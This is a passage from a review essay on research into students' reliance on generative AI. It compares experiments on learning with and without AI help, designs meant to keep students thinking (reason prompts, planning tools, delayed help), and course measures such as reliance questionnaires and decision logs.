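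This second experiment also shows why a drop in performance after the AI is taken away is poor evidence of harm. AI users' letters were 1.22 standard deviations better than those of people practising alone while they had the AI, but only 0.34 better once it was gone. A researcher who had followed only the AI users would probably have seen their work get much worse and might have called them dependent, although they had learned more than the people who practised alone.

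The benefit may well be smaller elsewhere. GPT-4o scored the letters on the same five principles that the AI tool applied. Two people who rated 100 of the letters agreed with GPT-4o about as well as they agreed with each other, so the scores aren't arbitrary. But when other people read pairs of letters and picked the one more likely to earn an interview, the gain was modest: they chose letters by AI users 54% of the time and letters by people who had practised alone 50% of the time.

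A day later, people who had practised alone did no better than those who hadn't practised at all (a difference of 0.05 standard deviations). They had spent only four minutes rewriting and then received a single AI-written suggestion for improvement, so their score was easy for AI users to beat. A third experiment, with 2,997 people, provided a tougher comparison by giving some participants personal feedback from professional editors. AI users scored 0.20 standard deviations higher than this group on the unaided test, but readers rated both groups' letters as equally likely to win an interview.

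In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) brought 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the US into computer labs. Each student had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic (blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing) and write an essay of about 500 words on it. They allowed AI in one lab and banned it in the other, at random. About 70% of students who were allowed AI used it. All the students then took a test on the topic without any help. About a week later they came back for another test and wrote a new essay on the same topic, again unaided.

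| Outcome | Advantage of students who were allowed AI |
|---|---|
| Essay written while AI was available | 0.34 standard deviations |
| Unaided test, same session | 7.2 percentage points (0.28 standard deviations) |
| Unaided test, a week later | 3.9 percentage points (0.21 standard deviations) |
| Unaided essay, a week later | 0.24 standard deviations |

Students with AI worked for about as long as the others, but spent less of that time writing and more of it reading and searching. They also enjoyed the work more. The most common use of ChatGPT was to explain concepts.

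The gains may depend on how students used the tool. Contractor and Reyes used chat logs to class 61% of AI users as working with the AI, 9% as having it do the work for them, and 27% as doing both. In the first session, students who had the AI do the work handed in higher-rated essays than students without AI, but this advantage was gone a week later. Students who worked with the AI stayed ahead on the tests.

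This breakdown is much weaker evidence than the main result. Students chose how to use the AI, so those who handed over the essay may have been less interested in learning about carbon capture to begin with. The group is also tiny, because if about half of the 211 students were allowed AI and 70% of those used it, then 9% of the users is six or seven people. The classification is also unstable, since Contractor and Reyes put 32% of AI users in the group that had AI do the work in the July 2026 version of the paper, compared with 9% in October.

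Cheating may have inflated the first test score. According to the July version, students who had been allowed AI while studying were 12.6 percentage points more likely to break the rules on the test that followed. Contractor and Reyes estimate that this could account for up to a third of the immediate gain.

The experiment also held study time roughly constant, as its researchers stress. In ordinary coursework, students often use AI to finish sooner, and a student who learns a little more per minute but studies for half as long will probably learn less. The experiment's tests also measured knowledge of a topic. Someone who understands carbon capture better will write a better essay about it, but may not have become a better writer or a better judge of other people's essays.

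### Practising with AI and doing worse without it

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found the opposite in three randomised experiments with 1,222 US adults recruited through Prolific. In each, some participants solved problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, while others solved the same problems alone. The researchers then removed the AI without warning, and everyone was given three more problems to solve unaided. Participants could skip any problem and wrong answers carried no penalty, so the researchers treat skipping as a sign of giving up.

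The first experiment tested people on fractions. After 12 practice problems, those who had used the AI solved 57% of the final three problems without it, compared with 74% for those who had never had it. They also skipped 20% of the final three, compared with 11%.

Part of this gap probably came from how the researchers excluded participants. They dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, to make sure the remaining participants could do basic fractions. But people with the AI could pass this check by asking it for the answers. The rule removed about a quarter of the group that never had AI help and only 3% of the AI group, so more people who were bad at fractions stayed in the AI group.

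In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues tested everyone before the AI appeared. They also gave the group without AI a sidebar with worked solutions to the pretest, and later removed both the sidebar and the AI, so that both groups lost something from the screen. The gap was smaller than in the first experiment, with AI users solving 71% of the final problems and the others 77% (p = .019). AI users skipped 10% and the others 7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, the gap in correct answers was larger (76% for AI users and 89% for the others), and AI users also skipped more often (8% compared with 1%).

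| Experiment | People analysed | Solved unaided, after AI | Solved unaided, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% |
| Fractions with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% |

In the second experiment, the harm was concentrated among people who mainly asked the AI for answers. They made up 61% of the AI group and solved 65% of the final problems. People who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as those who never had the AI, and the few who said they ignored it solved 89%. All these groups had done about equally well on the pretest. But participants chose how to use the AI, so the groups may have differed in ways that a pretest of three easy problems couldn't detect.

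These experiments make the comparison that the RiPPLE experiment lacks, and W is below N in all three. The practice took only minutes and the test came immediately afterwards, so nobody knows whether the difference would have lasted until the next day. People may also have done worse because they were annoyed at losing the AI, or had lost patience with arithmetic they had just seen a machine do in seconds. Liu and colleagues suggest something like the second explanation, that quick answers make unaided work feel harder than before.

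Evidence from schools suggests that the harm can last beyond the session in which students use AI. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) summarises an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which about 1,000 high school students practised mathematics with or without GPT-4. Students with unrestricted access did 48% better during practice than students without GPT-4, but 17% worse on the exam, which they sat without AI.

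### Mental effort in essay writing

Two widely discussed essay studies seem to support the more negative results, but neither tested whether people who had used AI then wrote worse without it than they would have after ordinary practice.

Fan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Beware of Metacognitive Laziness*, had 117 university students write an essay in English, their second language, and then spend an hour revising it. Some revised with ChatGPT, some with advice from a human writing expert, some with automated checking tools and some with no help. The ChatGPT users improved their essays by about two points more than each of the other groups. The groups did not differ significantly on tests of what they had learned about the topic and how well they could apply it to a new field.

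Fan and colleagues use "metacognitive laziness" to mean handing over to the AI the work of planning, checking and judging one's own thinking. They inferred it from mouse clicks and keystrokes. ChatGPT users tended to go back and forth between their essay and the chatbot, while students with no help returned to the readings more. The researchers acknowledge that they had no established measure of laziness. A student who rereads the source texts less often may be lazy, or may have got the same information from ChatGPT. Taken at face value, the knowledge tests show neither harm nor benefit from AI.

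The other study, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* by Kosmyna and colleagues (2025), used EEG, which records electrical activity in the brain through electrodes on the scalp. Fifty-four people wrote essays over three sessions with an AI model, with a search engine or with no tools. In a fourth session with 18 of them, the AI users wrote unaided and some people who had worked without tools used the AI. Kosmyna and colleagues reported that AI users had the weakest connections between brain regions and were worst at quoting from their own essays, and that these differences did not fully disappear when they wrote without AI.

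Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) raise several objections in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*. They calculate that a design like this needs about 159 people, and they point out that counting the connections that are stronger in one group than in another does not measure how hard either group's brains were working. They also found a contradiction about the withdrawal session. According to the results section, former AI users quoted more accurately than the people who had just gained the AI, but according to the discussion they quoted less accurately. People in that session were also writing on topics they had written about before, and no group kept the same tool for comparison. Failing to recite a sentence is also weak evidence of failing to learn, especially if an AI wrote the sentence.

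### What could explain the conflicting results

The experiments with a group that never had AI help differ in several ways, any of which might explain why some showed gains and others showed losses.

| Experiment | Help during practice | Practice without AI | Reward for good unaided work | Unaided score after AI compared with never having it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lira and colleagues, first experiment | A complete rewritten letter | About four minutes of rewriting | Yes | 0.38 higher; 0.41 higher a day later |
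| Contractor and Reyes | ChatGPT, used freely | The same 35 minutes with readings and the web | Yes | 0.28 higher on the test; 0.21 higher a week later |
| Liu and colleagues, fractions with a pretest | Answers or hints on request | The same problems, with corrections | No | 0.20 lower |
| Liu and colleagues, reading | Answers or hints on request | The same questions | No | 0.42 lower |

The last column is in standard deviations.

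How much people learn from a finished answer may depend on how much it reveals about the way to reach it. This may explain the results better than a rule that hints help and answers harm. Liu and colleagues' second experiment fits that rule, but the cover letters don't, because the AI there did the whole task and people still learned from it. One of the fraction problems was (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6, and reading that the answer is 5/16 teaches nothing about subtracting fractions. But people who see a rambling cover letter next to a short, clear version of it can see most of what there is to learn. Lira and colleagues make the same distinction when they warn that their result may not carry over to mathematics or programming.

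What people learn from practising without AI matters just as much, because it is the baseline for judging the AI users. In the fractions experiments, anyone who got a problem wrong immediately saw the correct solution, which is a good way to practise. People who used the AI to skip the attempt missed that feedback. Those who practised cover letters alone gained almost nothing, so the AI had little useful practice to displace. Peer review courses probably vary in the same way. A student may lose little by practising with an AI coach if she otherwise gets no feedback on her reviews, but more if a teacher would have discussed each one with her.

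Rewards could also explain some of the conflict. Lira and colleagues offered an incentive for doing well on the unaided test, and Contractor and Reyes gave students lottery tickets for correct answers. Liu and colleagues told participants that their pay did not depend on getting problems right. If losing an AI makes people less willing to try, the effect will be larger where trying earns them nothing, and a reward may hide it. This matters for interpreting the RiPPLE experiment because, in a later course on that platform, students earned marks mainly for effort in reviewing. A student who could write a better review without prompts may therefore have had little reason to do so.

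Delayed testing can't explain the opposite results. Both studies that found gains also tested people immediately, as Liu and colleagues did, and found gains then too. But testing people again later does help show whether an effect is more than a temporary mood. The cover-letter advantage was as large after a day, and the Middlebury advantage was smaller after a week. Nobody has checked whether people who gave up on fraction problems a minute after losing GPT-5 would still give up a week later.

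Existing skill may also matter, but the evidence is mixed. Contractor and Reyes cite an experiment in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. In the July version of their own study, the students with the lowest grades gained least. Beginners may not be able to see what makes an AI's version better. However, Lira and colleagues found that weak writers gained as much as strong ones, and another study that Contractor and Reyes cite found that adults with less education kept some of their gains after AI help ended.

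Peer review involves both kinds of task. Wording a comment is like writing a cover letter, because a good example shows how to give a reason, point to a passage and suggest a change. A student who reads several good comments will probably write better-formed ones without the AI. Finding the fault is more like the fractions. If an AI tells Lena that an essay on bike lanes lacks figures for streets without them, she sees the result of comparing the essay's claim with its evidence, but not how to make that comparison. When she reviews the next essay, on school uniforms and exam results, she still has to think of asking about schools without uniforms.

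Students' skill at explaining criticisms and their skill at finding faults could change in opposite directions, and a single quality score would average out the difference. The RiPPLE measures couldn't separate the two either, since a review can be long, original and relevant to the material but still wrong. A withdrawal test of peer review would have to mark them separately, by having people rate the explanations and count how many of the serious faults in an unfamiliar essay each student finds.

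## Tool designs meant to keep students thinking

Accepting an AI suggestion usually takes less effort than judging it, but designers can change how much effort each takes. The highlighting in FeedbackWriter, the tool in the Michigan trial, made judging easier. Other designs make accepting harder, offer no finished text to accept, or withhold AI help until the student has tried alone.

Friction, which researchers also call a cognitive forcing function, is a step that designers deliberately add before someone can accept a suggestion. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, trace the idea to medicine and aviation. A doctor, for example, might have to name an alternative diagnosis before settling on the first. An AI tool can delay its advice, wait until someone asks for it, or make people say why it might be wrong.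 Ghosh and colleagues describe an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which steps like these reduced over-reliance more than explanations of the AI's advice did. People often found the most effective steps frustrating.

Explaining the AI's suggestions would be a gentler remedy, but the evidence on explanations conflicts. Welzel and Vincent cite work in which easily understood explanations reduced over-reliance. Ghosh and colleagues cite work in which explanations made no difference or made people trust the AI more, because people took the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. Both findings could be true if explanations help only when they make the advice quicker to check.

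### Asking for a reason before each decision

At Cornell University, Tao and colleagues tested friction on students who were revising their own work rather than reviewing a classmate's. In a class activity, students on a data science course had 20 minutes to write a short proposal that took a side in a debate about teaching and explained how they would test their position with data. GPT-4.1 then wrote eight suggestions for each proposal, four sound and four flawed in ways the researchers had specified.

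| Subject | Sound suggestion | Flawed suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Relevant theory that supports the hypothesis | An invented or misapplied theory with made-up references |
| Data | Useful details about collecting the data | A data source that has nothing to do with the proposal |
| Analysis | A workable improvement to the analysis | An illogical reading of the possible results |
| Writing | A real problem with clarity, structure or grammar | Moving the hypothesis behind a long background section |

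Tao and colleagues read 152 of the suggestions and found that 147 were as intended. Students saw all eight at once, above a note that AI content can include mistakes. Their next task was randomly assigned. One group of 65 accepted or rejected each suggestion, and another group of 64 did the same and had to write a brief reason for every decision.

| | Chose only | Chose and gave reasons |
|---|---|---|
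| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Selectivity gap | 16 points | 45 points |
| Students who accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |
| Median time to decide, students who accepted all eight | 53 seconds | 123 seconds |
| Median time to decide, everyone else | 121 seconds | 297 seconds |

The selectivity gap, which separated Lena from Omar earlier, is the acceptance rate for sound suggestions minus the rate for flawed ones. A student who accepts everything or rejects everything scores 0. Writing reasons widened the gap by 29 points, 24 of them from rejecting more flawed suggestions. The other five, from accepting more sound ones, could easily be chance. Students accepted each of the four flawed suggestions less often. If they had only become more suspicious of the AI, they would have rejected more sound suggestions too.

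Fewer students accepted all eight suggestions when they had to give reasons, although that difference could be due to chance (p = .068). It also explains only part of the improvement. Without the students who accepted everything, the acceptance rate for flawed suggestions works out to about 49% among those who only chose whether to accept and 30% among those who also gave reasons.

A third group, of 62 students, was meant to test the layout of commercial assistants, with options to accept all the suggestions, reject all of them or accept some. Because of a mistake in setting up the software, students who chose "some" could select only one suggestion, so Tao and colleagues used only the initial choice between all, none and some. In this group 32% accepted everything, compared with 31% of the students who had to decide on each suggestion separately. Tao and colleagues conclude that extra clicks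 do not make people deliberate. That may be right, but with groups this small, the study could have missed a difference of ten percentage points. The software mistake also means that nobody knows how many flawed suggestions the third group would have accepted.

The experiment also cannot separate the effect of giving reasons from the effect of spending more time. Among students who did not accept every suggestion, those who had to write reasons took about three minutes longer, or 22 seconds per suggestion. Tao and colleagues propose adding a group that would write something equally long without judging the suggestions.

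Three minutes is a small price when half the suggestions are bad, but half is far more than a current model would get wrong. The requirement kept out about 24 of every 100 flawed suggestions, so its cost can be estimated:

reasons written for each flawed suggestion kept out = 1 ÷ (share of suggestions that are flawed × 0.24)

When half the suggestions are flawed, students write about eight reasons for each bad suggestion they keep out, which takes about three minutes. When one in ten is flawed, they write about 42, which takes about 15 minutes. This assumes that writing reasons works equally well when flaws are rare, but it might work less well, because students who seldom find a mistake have less cause to look for one. A teacher could save time by asking for reasons only when a suggestion concerns the argument or the evidence, and letting students accept comma corrections without giving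 one.

### What the students wrote

Many of the reasons students gave were weak. When they accepted a flawed suggestion, they most often gave a vague endorsement, such as "worth adding" or "it's reasonable". Others applied a general rule without checking whether it fit. One student accepted the invented theory because "extra evidence always nice". Some repeated the AI's claimed benefits, such as better flow. Students who accepted all eight suggestions usually wrote short, superficial reasons, and some gave the same reason several times.

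Some students rejected a flawed suggestion without seeing the flaw. Of those who turned down the invented theory, 24 said it contradicted their argument or was irrelevant to it, and 18 of these gave no other reason. Only 14 questioned whether the theory was true. One noticed that the journal's name sounded made up, and others knew enough about learning to see that the claim was wrong. Some students seemed to think that a proposal should never mention evidence against its position, which would lead them to reject good advice elsewhere.

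The students did better with the illogical reading of the results, and in 22 rejections they identified the fault in the reasoning. They could see that flaw on the page, whereas spotting an invented theory takes knowledge of the field or a search. In peer review, a suggestion that misreads the classmate's essay is more like the faulty logic, because the reviewer can check it against the essay. A suggestion that relies on outside facts, such as how cities usually record cycling injuries, is more like the invented theory.

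Tao and colleagues measured only students' decisions about the suggestions, not whether the revised proposals were better. They also did not test the students again without requiring reasons, so students may judge suggestions better only while the requirement is in place. On RiPPLE, reviews got worse when the prompts stopped, and a checklist only partly made up for their absence. A later test could give both groups a new set of mixed suggestions, with no reasons required, and compare their selectivity gaps. It would also need to check whether students who had written reasons could find more faults in an unfamiliar proposal without any suggestions.

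### Which question to ask

Students can type any reason into a box that asks for "a reason", so a more specific question might work better. Ghosh and colleagues compared two such questions with 214 people who were using AI for writing tasks typical of office work. The AI first presented a plan of the steps it would take, along with a draft. Before reviewing the draft, one group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another had to work out how the result would change if a key step were different, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

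Asking about assumptions reduced over-reliance most and did not increase mental effort. Adding the what-if question brought no further benefit and may have done harm. People rated the what-if question as more helpful, though, so a company choosing by user ratings would have picked the less effective design.

The question about assumptions would suit a text suggestion in a peer review. Suppose a tool suggests that Lena tell her classmate that the bike-lane essay gives no figures for streets without bike lanes. If the tool asks why she accepts the suggestion, she can write "good point", but if it asks what would have to be true of the essay for the comment to be fair, she has to answer that the figures appear nowhere in it, and she may then read to the last page to check. Nobody has tested this in peer review, and Ghosh and colleagues' questions were about the AI's plan for a whole document,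 not a single comment.

### A planning tool in a writing course

Some tools leave most of the writing to the student and help with the thinking before or after it. VISAR, which Yang and colleagues tried out in first-year writing classes at the University of Notre Dame, does this mainly through a diagram of the argument. Students enter claims and evidence in boxes and rearrange them, and the text changes to match. VISAR also writes drafts, but they are deliberately rough, and students are supposed to revise them.

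Yang and colleagues conclude that students given tools for planning naturally choose to use them. In the logs, 71% of actions involved the diagram and only 6% were requests to regenerate the draft. But most of the diagram actions were edits to the text in a box, which accumulate as a student types, while one regeneration request can replace pages. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how much of the thinking or writing the students did themselves.

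Students who worked more on the diagram did better on some aspects of their essays, namely explaining why their evidence supported their claims and addressing opposing views. Stronger writers may simply have used the tool differently, which could also explain why students who regenerated more had weaker essays.

The study included a limited test of learning. In one of the three classes, 14 students took an eight-question quiz on argumentative writing before and after using VISAR, and their average score rose from 5.8 to 7.5. They answered the same questions both times, had a 75-minute lesson on the tool in between, and had no comparison group. The quiz tested whether students knew rules, such as that every main claim needs evidence, but a student can know that rule and still miss an unsupported claim in a classmate's essay. Yang and colleagues did not ask anyone to write a new essay without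 the tool.

### A tool that asks questions like a tutor

Writor, the prototype that Liu and colleagues modelled on university writing centres, goes further than VISAR by trying not to give students any text they could paste. One tutor interviewed for the project never gives a student more than four words in a row, because students tend to seize on whatever sentence the tutor says.

A student using Writor first describes the assignment, the likely readers and what needs improving. Writor proposes five goals, and the student picks some or writes others. Writor then attaches up to five criticisms and three pieces of praise to passages in the draft. Each criticism ends with a question, and may describe how a reader would react to the passage or offer an analogy. If the student asks for an example, Writor first looks for a passage in the student's own draft that already follows the advice.

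The 30 teachers, tutors and AI researchers who tried the prototype gave its feedback an average of 3.00 out of five for helpfulness. They rated its balance of praise and criticism highest (3.84) and its specificity lowest. They rated the feedback below a tutor's but preferred it to that of ordinary chatbots, though they made the chatbot comparison from memory, without seeing a chatbot's comments on the same draft. Only eight used their own writing. The rest worked on a sample essay or cover letter, so they couldn't experience being stuck on a sentence of their own and getting a question in return.

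A language model can still supply text after being told not to. Four of the reviewers reported getting sentences they could use. When Liu and colleagues read those four chats, they found usable text in 5 of 94 exchanges. That rate is low, but a student who wants a sentence will ask more persistently than an expert testing the tool.

Three of the reviewers thought Writor could show students what a good peer review looks like. One suggested that a teacher's comments are a poor model because students take them differently. The idea is plausible, but no student has used Writor in a study, so its effect on learning is unknown.

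### Fixed questions did as well as a chatbot

The most careful test of such a tool comes from EPFL, the Swiss university that developed Reviewriter and Hamta. It concerns reflective writing, in which students look back on an experience and work out what they learned. An earlier EPFL tool, Reflectium, gave students AI feedback on worked examples or a simulated instructor to talk to. In *Metacognition meets AI*, Neshaei, Mejia-Domenzain and colleagues (2025) reported benefits from adding AI to both.

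The newer tool, Pensée, helps at an earlier stage. A chatbot asks why an event at work went well or badly, what it reminds the student of, and what the student would do differently. Pensée picks out key ideas from the answers and gives each a short title and a quotation from the student. The student writes the reflection with these notes on screen and can paste in the quotations. Afterwards, the AI marks which of six standard parts of a reflection it contains.

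In *Moving Beyond Review*, Neshaei, Davis and Käser (2026) tested this with 93 trainee medical assistants in Switzerland, aged 15 to 19 and not at university. About half planned with the chatbot, while the others answered the same questions in fixed text boxes and saw their full answers as they wrote. Both groups received AI feedback on structure. Everyone also wrote one reflection the week before and another up to a week afterwards, both without the planning help.

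| | Before | With the tool | Afterwards, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth of reflection (0 to 1), chatbot | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Depth of reflection (0 to 1), fixed questions | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Parts present (of 6), chatbot | 2.13 | 4.38 | 2.40 |
| Parts present (of 6), fixed questions | 2.10 | 4.71 | 2.42 |

The chatbot made no detectable difference to either score. Students treated it like a worksheet, and only three of the 45 who had it ever asked it a question. Students' answers shrank from about 25 words at the start of the conversation to 8 at the end, and answers in the fixed boxes shrank just as sharply.

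Both groups wrote much better reflections with the tool and lost nearly all of the gain without it, which Neshaei and colleagues describe as limited transfer. Like the RiPPLE experiment, this one had no group that worked without assistance throughout, so it can't show that students became dependent. The scores with the tool may also overstate its benefit, because students wrote about something they had handled well that week and about something that had gone wrong in the other two weeks.

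In this study, a form with good questions worked as well as a chatbot, so teachers could apply the result without AI. A peer review form could ask what the essay claims, which evidence supports the claim, and what else could explain that evidence. But to make a habit of asking these questions, students would probably need to keep using the form or practise without it.

### Showing AI help only after an attempt

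A tool can also leave room for students' own ideas by waiting before it offers finished ones. Reviewriter waited until the writer had written 25 words, and the Princeton assistants had to grade an answer before they saw a draft comment on it. In the experiment on health arguments by Qin and colleagues, described earlier, people who had to write three ideas of their own before using the AI ended up with ideas less like the AI's. They also felt a stronger sense of authorship (4.99 out of seven, compared with 3.97) and finished more confident in their creativity. People who had the AI from the start lost confidence during the task, and one wrote that its speed "devalues the time that goes into my own thought process". Those who wrote their own ideas first took about two minutes longer on average (711 seconds, compared with 575).

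*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) reports a larger experiment that included people who never had AI. The 393 online participants had to decide whether a town should accept a company's offer to clean up water it had polluted, and defend their decision in an essay based on seven documents. They had either 10 or 30 minutes. A chatbot with access to all the documents was available for the first third of that time, the last third, all of it, or none of it.

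Essays earned a point for each valid argument, each reference to a document and each comment on a source's reliability, and lost points for invented facts, repetition and writing errors.

| Chatbot available | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

With only 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot early or throughout did better than those who got it at the end. With 30 minutes the order reversed, and people who had worked alone first scored about a point higher. No two individual groups differed reliably at 30 minutes. Combining the two groups that started with the chatbot and comparing them with the two that didn't gives a gap of 1.2 points, which the published standard errors suggest is unlikely to be chance. But that grouping is based on the pattern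 in the results, so it deserves less trust than a comparison planned in advance.

Starting with the chatbot seems to have removed the benefit of extra time. People who started alone came up with about two more arguments of their own in 30 minutes than in 10, while those who started with the chatbot came up with almost no more, even if they lost it after 10 minutes and had 20 left to work alone. In the 30-minute groups, people who had the chatbot throughout also remembered fewer of the documents than people who never had it.

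People who got help late scored no higher on their essays than people with no AI, but their essays were less one-sided. Eight people who had argued only against the offer added an average of two arguments for it that also appeared in the chatbot's answers. Late help might likewise remind reviewers of an essay's strengths when they have listed only its faults, or the reverse.

For students, the 10-minute column may be more realistic. A student who starts a peer review shortly before the deadline is like the people who scored 1.86, many of whom said they couldn't use the chatbot effectively in the three minutes they had it. A rule that the AI appears only after an attempt would then leave the student with a worse review and little time to learn from the attempt, so the rule needs a schedule that allows for it. *Writing With Machines and Peers* (2025) describes a course with such a schedule.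 Students submitted their own draft in the fourth week, got AI feedback on it, revised it, and gave it to classmates for review in the fifth, with the same criteria for both kinds of feedback.

Some students delay using AI without being told to. In *Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior* (2026), a small study, six of the eight people with unlimited access to an AI model began their essays without it. But in the larger group that Jelson and colleagues recorded, 14 of 77 students pasted in an essay and barely edited it.

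Early help isn't always harmful either. In the Middlebury experiment by Contractor and Reyes, students who could use ChatGPT from the first minute still learned more than the others, and they mostly asked it to explain concepts. Zhi and colleagues' participants could ask for summaries of documents that they were supposed to evaluate themselves. Early help may be useful if it explains what a student needs to know before judging, but harmful if it makes the judgment for them. For example, a reviewer who doesn't know what a control group is could ask about that first and about the essay's faults last.

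### Time, annoyance and weaker writers

All of these designs add time to a task that many students want to finish. The extra time is only a few minutes per review, but it recurs with every review, and a student can avoid it by opening an ordinary chatbot in another window. On RiPPLE, where students had to start a chat with the AI themselves, almost none started one and then edited their work. If a course tool is slower than ChatGPT, the students who most need to slow down may be the first to stop using it. None of these experiments could measure that, because participants had no access to other tools or researchers told them not to use any.

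Students annoyed by a good question can also start answering it by rote. The Cornell students wrote eight reasons in a single ungraded activity, and some were already repeating themselves. By the tenth review of a semester, "not really necessary" could be the standard answer. Grading the reasons, as some courses do with decision logs, would motivate students to write better ones, but someone would have to read them. Planning tools have a similar problem, since some of the VISAR students found their diagrams overwhelming once their arguments grew complicated.

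The hardest drawback to judge is the loss of help for weaker writers. Asking students for a reason lets them use what they already know but doesn't fill gaps in their knowledge. Tao and colleagues warn that if the students who catch an invented theory are those who already know the real ones, friction will mostly help students who were already doing well. They could not check this because their activity was anonymous and did not test prior knowledge.

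Withholding text also disadvantages weaker writers. A student who sees that an essay's conclusion is too strong, but can't put the criticism into English, gets little help from another question. In the cover-letter experiments by Lira and colleagues, people learned more from reading a finished AI rewrite than from practising alone, and weak writers gained as much as strong ones. Students can't learn this way from a tool that never shows a finished sentence. If the tool showed a well-written comment after the student had attempted one, the student would get both the practice and the example. Trainee teachers in a study by Greisel, Hornstein and Kollar worked in roughly this way, though the first wave of data showed no detectable benefit.

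## How courses monitor and limit students' reliance on AI

Teachers can also limit reliance through the course, whichever AI tool students use. They can ask students about their AI habits, collect records of what students did with AI output, or decide when students use AI during an assignment.

### Asking students about their habits

A questionnaire is an easy way to find out how a class relies on AI. In 2026, Hossain and Nawmi developed the GenAI Reliance Types Scale for academic writing. Students rate their agreement with 20 statements on a scale of 1 to 7. The statements cover four types of reliance, one of which has two parts. The averages below come from 382 undergraduates at a US public university.

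| Type of reliance | What the student does | One of the statements, shortened | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic: deliberate use | Plans when and why to use AI | Sets clear objectives before each writing session | 3.54 |
| Strategic: critical evaluation | Checks the output before using it | Verifies facts against authoritative sources | 5.11 |
| Instrumental | Hands over limited tasks | Has AI rephrase or clarify complex sentences | 3.92 |
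| Dependent | Hands over most of the writing and accepts what comes back | Accepts output by default, even for sections the student could write | 2.64 |
| Dialogic | Develops ideas in a back-and-forth with the AI | Uses AI as a brainstorming partner | 4.29 |

Hossain and Nawmi found that students' answers group together as the theory predicts if planning and checking count as separate habits, but not if they count as a single strategic type. The five sets of statements were reasonably consistent internally, with reliability between 0.75 and 0.88, where 1 is perfect. Women and men seemed to understand the statements in the same way, as did students from different subjects and kinds of families. The researchers also interviewed 14 of the students, chosen to include both low and high scorers, and their accounts of their AI use broadly matched the statements.

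Scores for critical evaluation and dependent reliance were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.09). This is surprising because one of the statements measuring dependent reliance is that the student rarely questions the AI's accuracy, so students who check more should score clearly lower on it. Perhaps students who use AI a lot agree with more statements of every kind, or perhaps the same student checks some assignments and not others. The interviews support the second explanation, since all 14 students described more than one type of reliance.

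The rest of the evidence comes from the same survey. Strategic students scored higher on AI literacy, and dependent students felt more capable when writing with AI, but both findings also rely on students' ratings of themselves. Hossain and Nawmi did not mark the students' writing or look at their chats.

The interviews also showed how self-reports can mislead. Seven students described handing over large amounts of work to AI, but all described it as past behaviour. One had used AI for almost every assignment until she realised "I wasn't learning anything, so I stopped". These students may have changed, or they may have been unwilling to admit to a current habit. Another student avoided AI because of a disputed cheating accusation, but the questionnaire doesn't distinguish this from deliberate restraint. Hossain and Nawmi advise against sorting students into fixed types or using the scores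 to look for misconduct.

Over-reliance is especially hard for students to report, because a student who accepts a flawed suggestion usually doesn't know it is flawed. The students in this survey gave themselves their highest marks for checking, while the Cornell students Tao and colleagues studied accepted 65% of flawed suggestions when they didn't have to give reasons. These were different students, but the contrast is a reason to doubt the self-ratings.

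Students may answer more accurately when asked about a task they have just finished than about their habits. Hou, Zhu and colleagues took this approach at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, in *Measuring Undergraduate Students' Reliance on Generative AI During Problem-Solving*. Their scale separates reflective, cautious, thoughtless and collaborative use. Collaborative use means discussing AI output with group mates. Thoughtless use, such as pasting in the AI's answer without major changes, resembles Hossain and Nawmi's dependent type, and cautious use resembles critical evaluation. Hou and colleagues also compared high scorers' answers with their chat histories.

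They found that reflective, thoughtless and collaborative use of AI were all higher when students built a 3D maze than when they drafted a policy. If reliance changes this much with the task, a score for academic writing in general may not predict how a student uses AI in a peer review. None of Hossain and Nawmi's 20 statements mentions reviewing.

Hossain and Nawmi also describe the AIDep-22, a scale for Chinese undergraduates that measures AI dependence as a disposition. It covers emotional dependence, loss of control, and reliance on AI for thinking and everyday tasks. Like the other two scales, it can't replace a withdrawal test.

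### Keeping a log of decisions

In a decision log, students write down what the AI gave them, what they did with it and why. The log resembles the box for reasons in the Cornell experiment, but it works with any AI tool and relies on students to fill it in.

The best-documented example comes from software engineering, not writing. In *Making the Invisible Visible*, Shakiba and Chaffey (2026) describe the AI Journal they introduced in a first-year course at the University of Sydney. Students record each prompt, the AI's answer, the purpose of the exchange and the tool they used. They then explain how they checked the answer, rate their confidence in that check, and list any corrections. They also describe a moment when they challenged or rejected something the AI produced, explain what knowledge they used to do so, and name the parts of the task that would have been hard without AI.

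The course taught students how to keep the journal, using short comics about over-reliance and a practice entry. From the fourth week, each student had to submit a journal or declare that they hadn't used AI that week. The journals carried no marks, and staff promised never to use them to lower a grade. Students said in class that documenting a five-prompt conversation usually took less than 15 minutes.

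Staff who read the journals found that students seldom rejected an AI answer because of an obvious error. More often they rejected it because it was plausible but too generic, impossible with the software they had, or contrary to the assignment. The journals also recorded decisions that the finished work would not have shown. One student realised that the AI's plan broke a core requirement and rebuilt the design another way. Another kept going back to the AI despite its invalid assumptions, because that was quicker than learning the syntax.

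In *Who Is Doing the Thinking?* (2026), Shakiba and Chaffey classified all 962 prompts in the journals by how much of the thinking the student had done before asking. In 84% of the prompts, the student had contributed something beyond the task itself. About two-thirds of the variation was among each student's own prompts, so the stage of the project seemed to matter more than the person. This fits what Hou and colleagues found about tasks.

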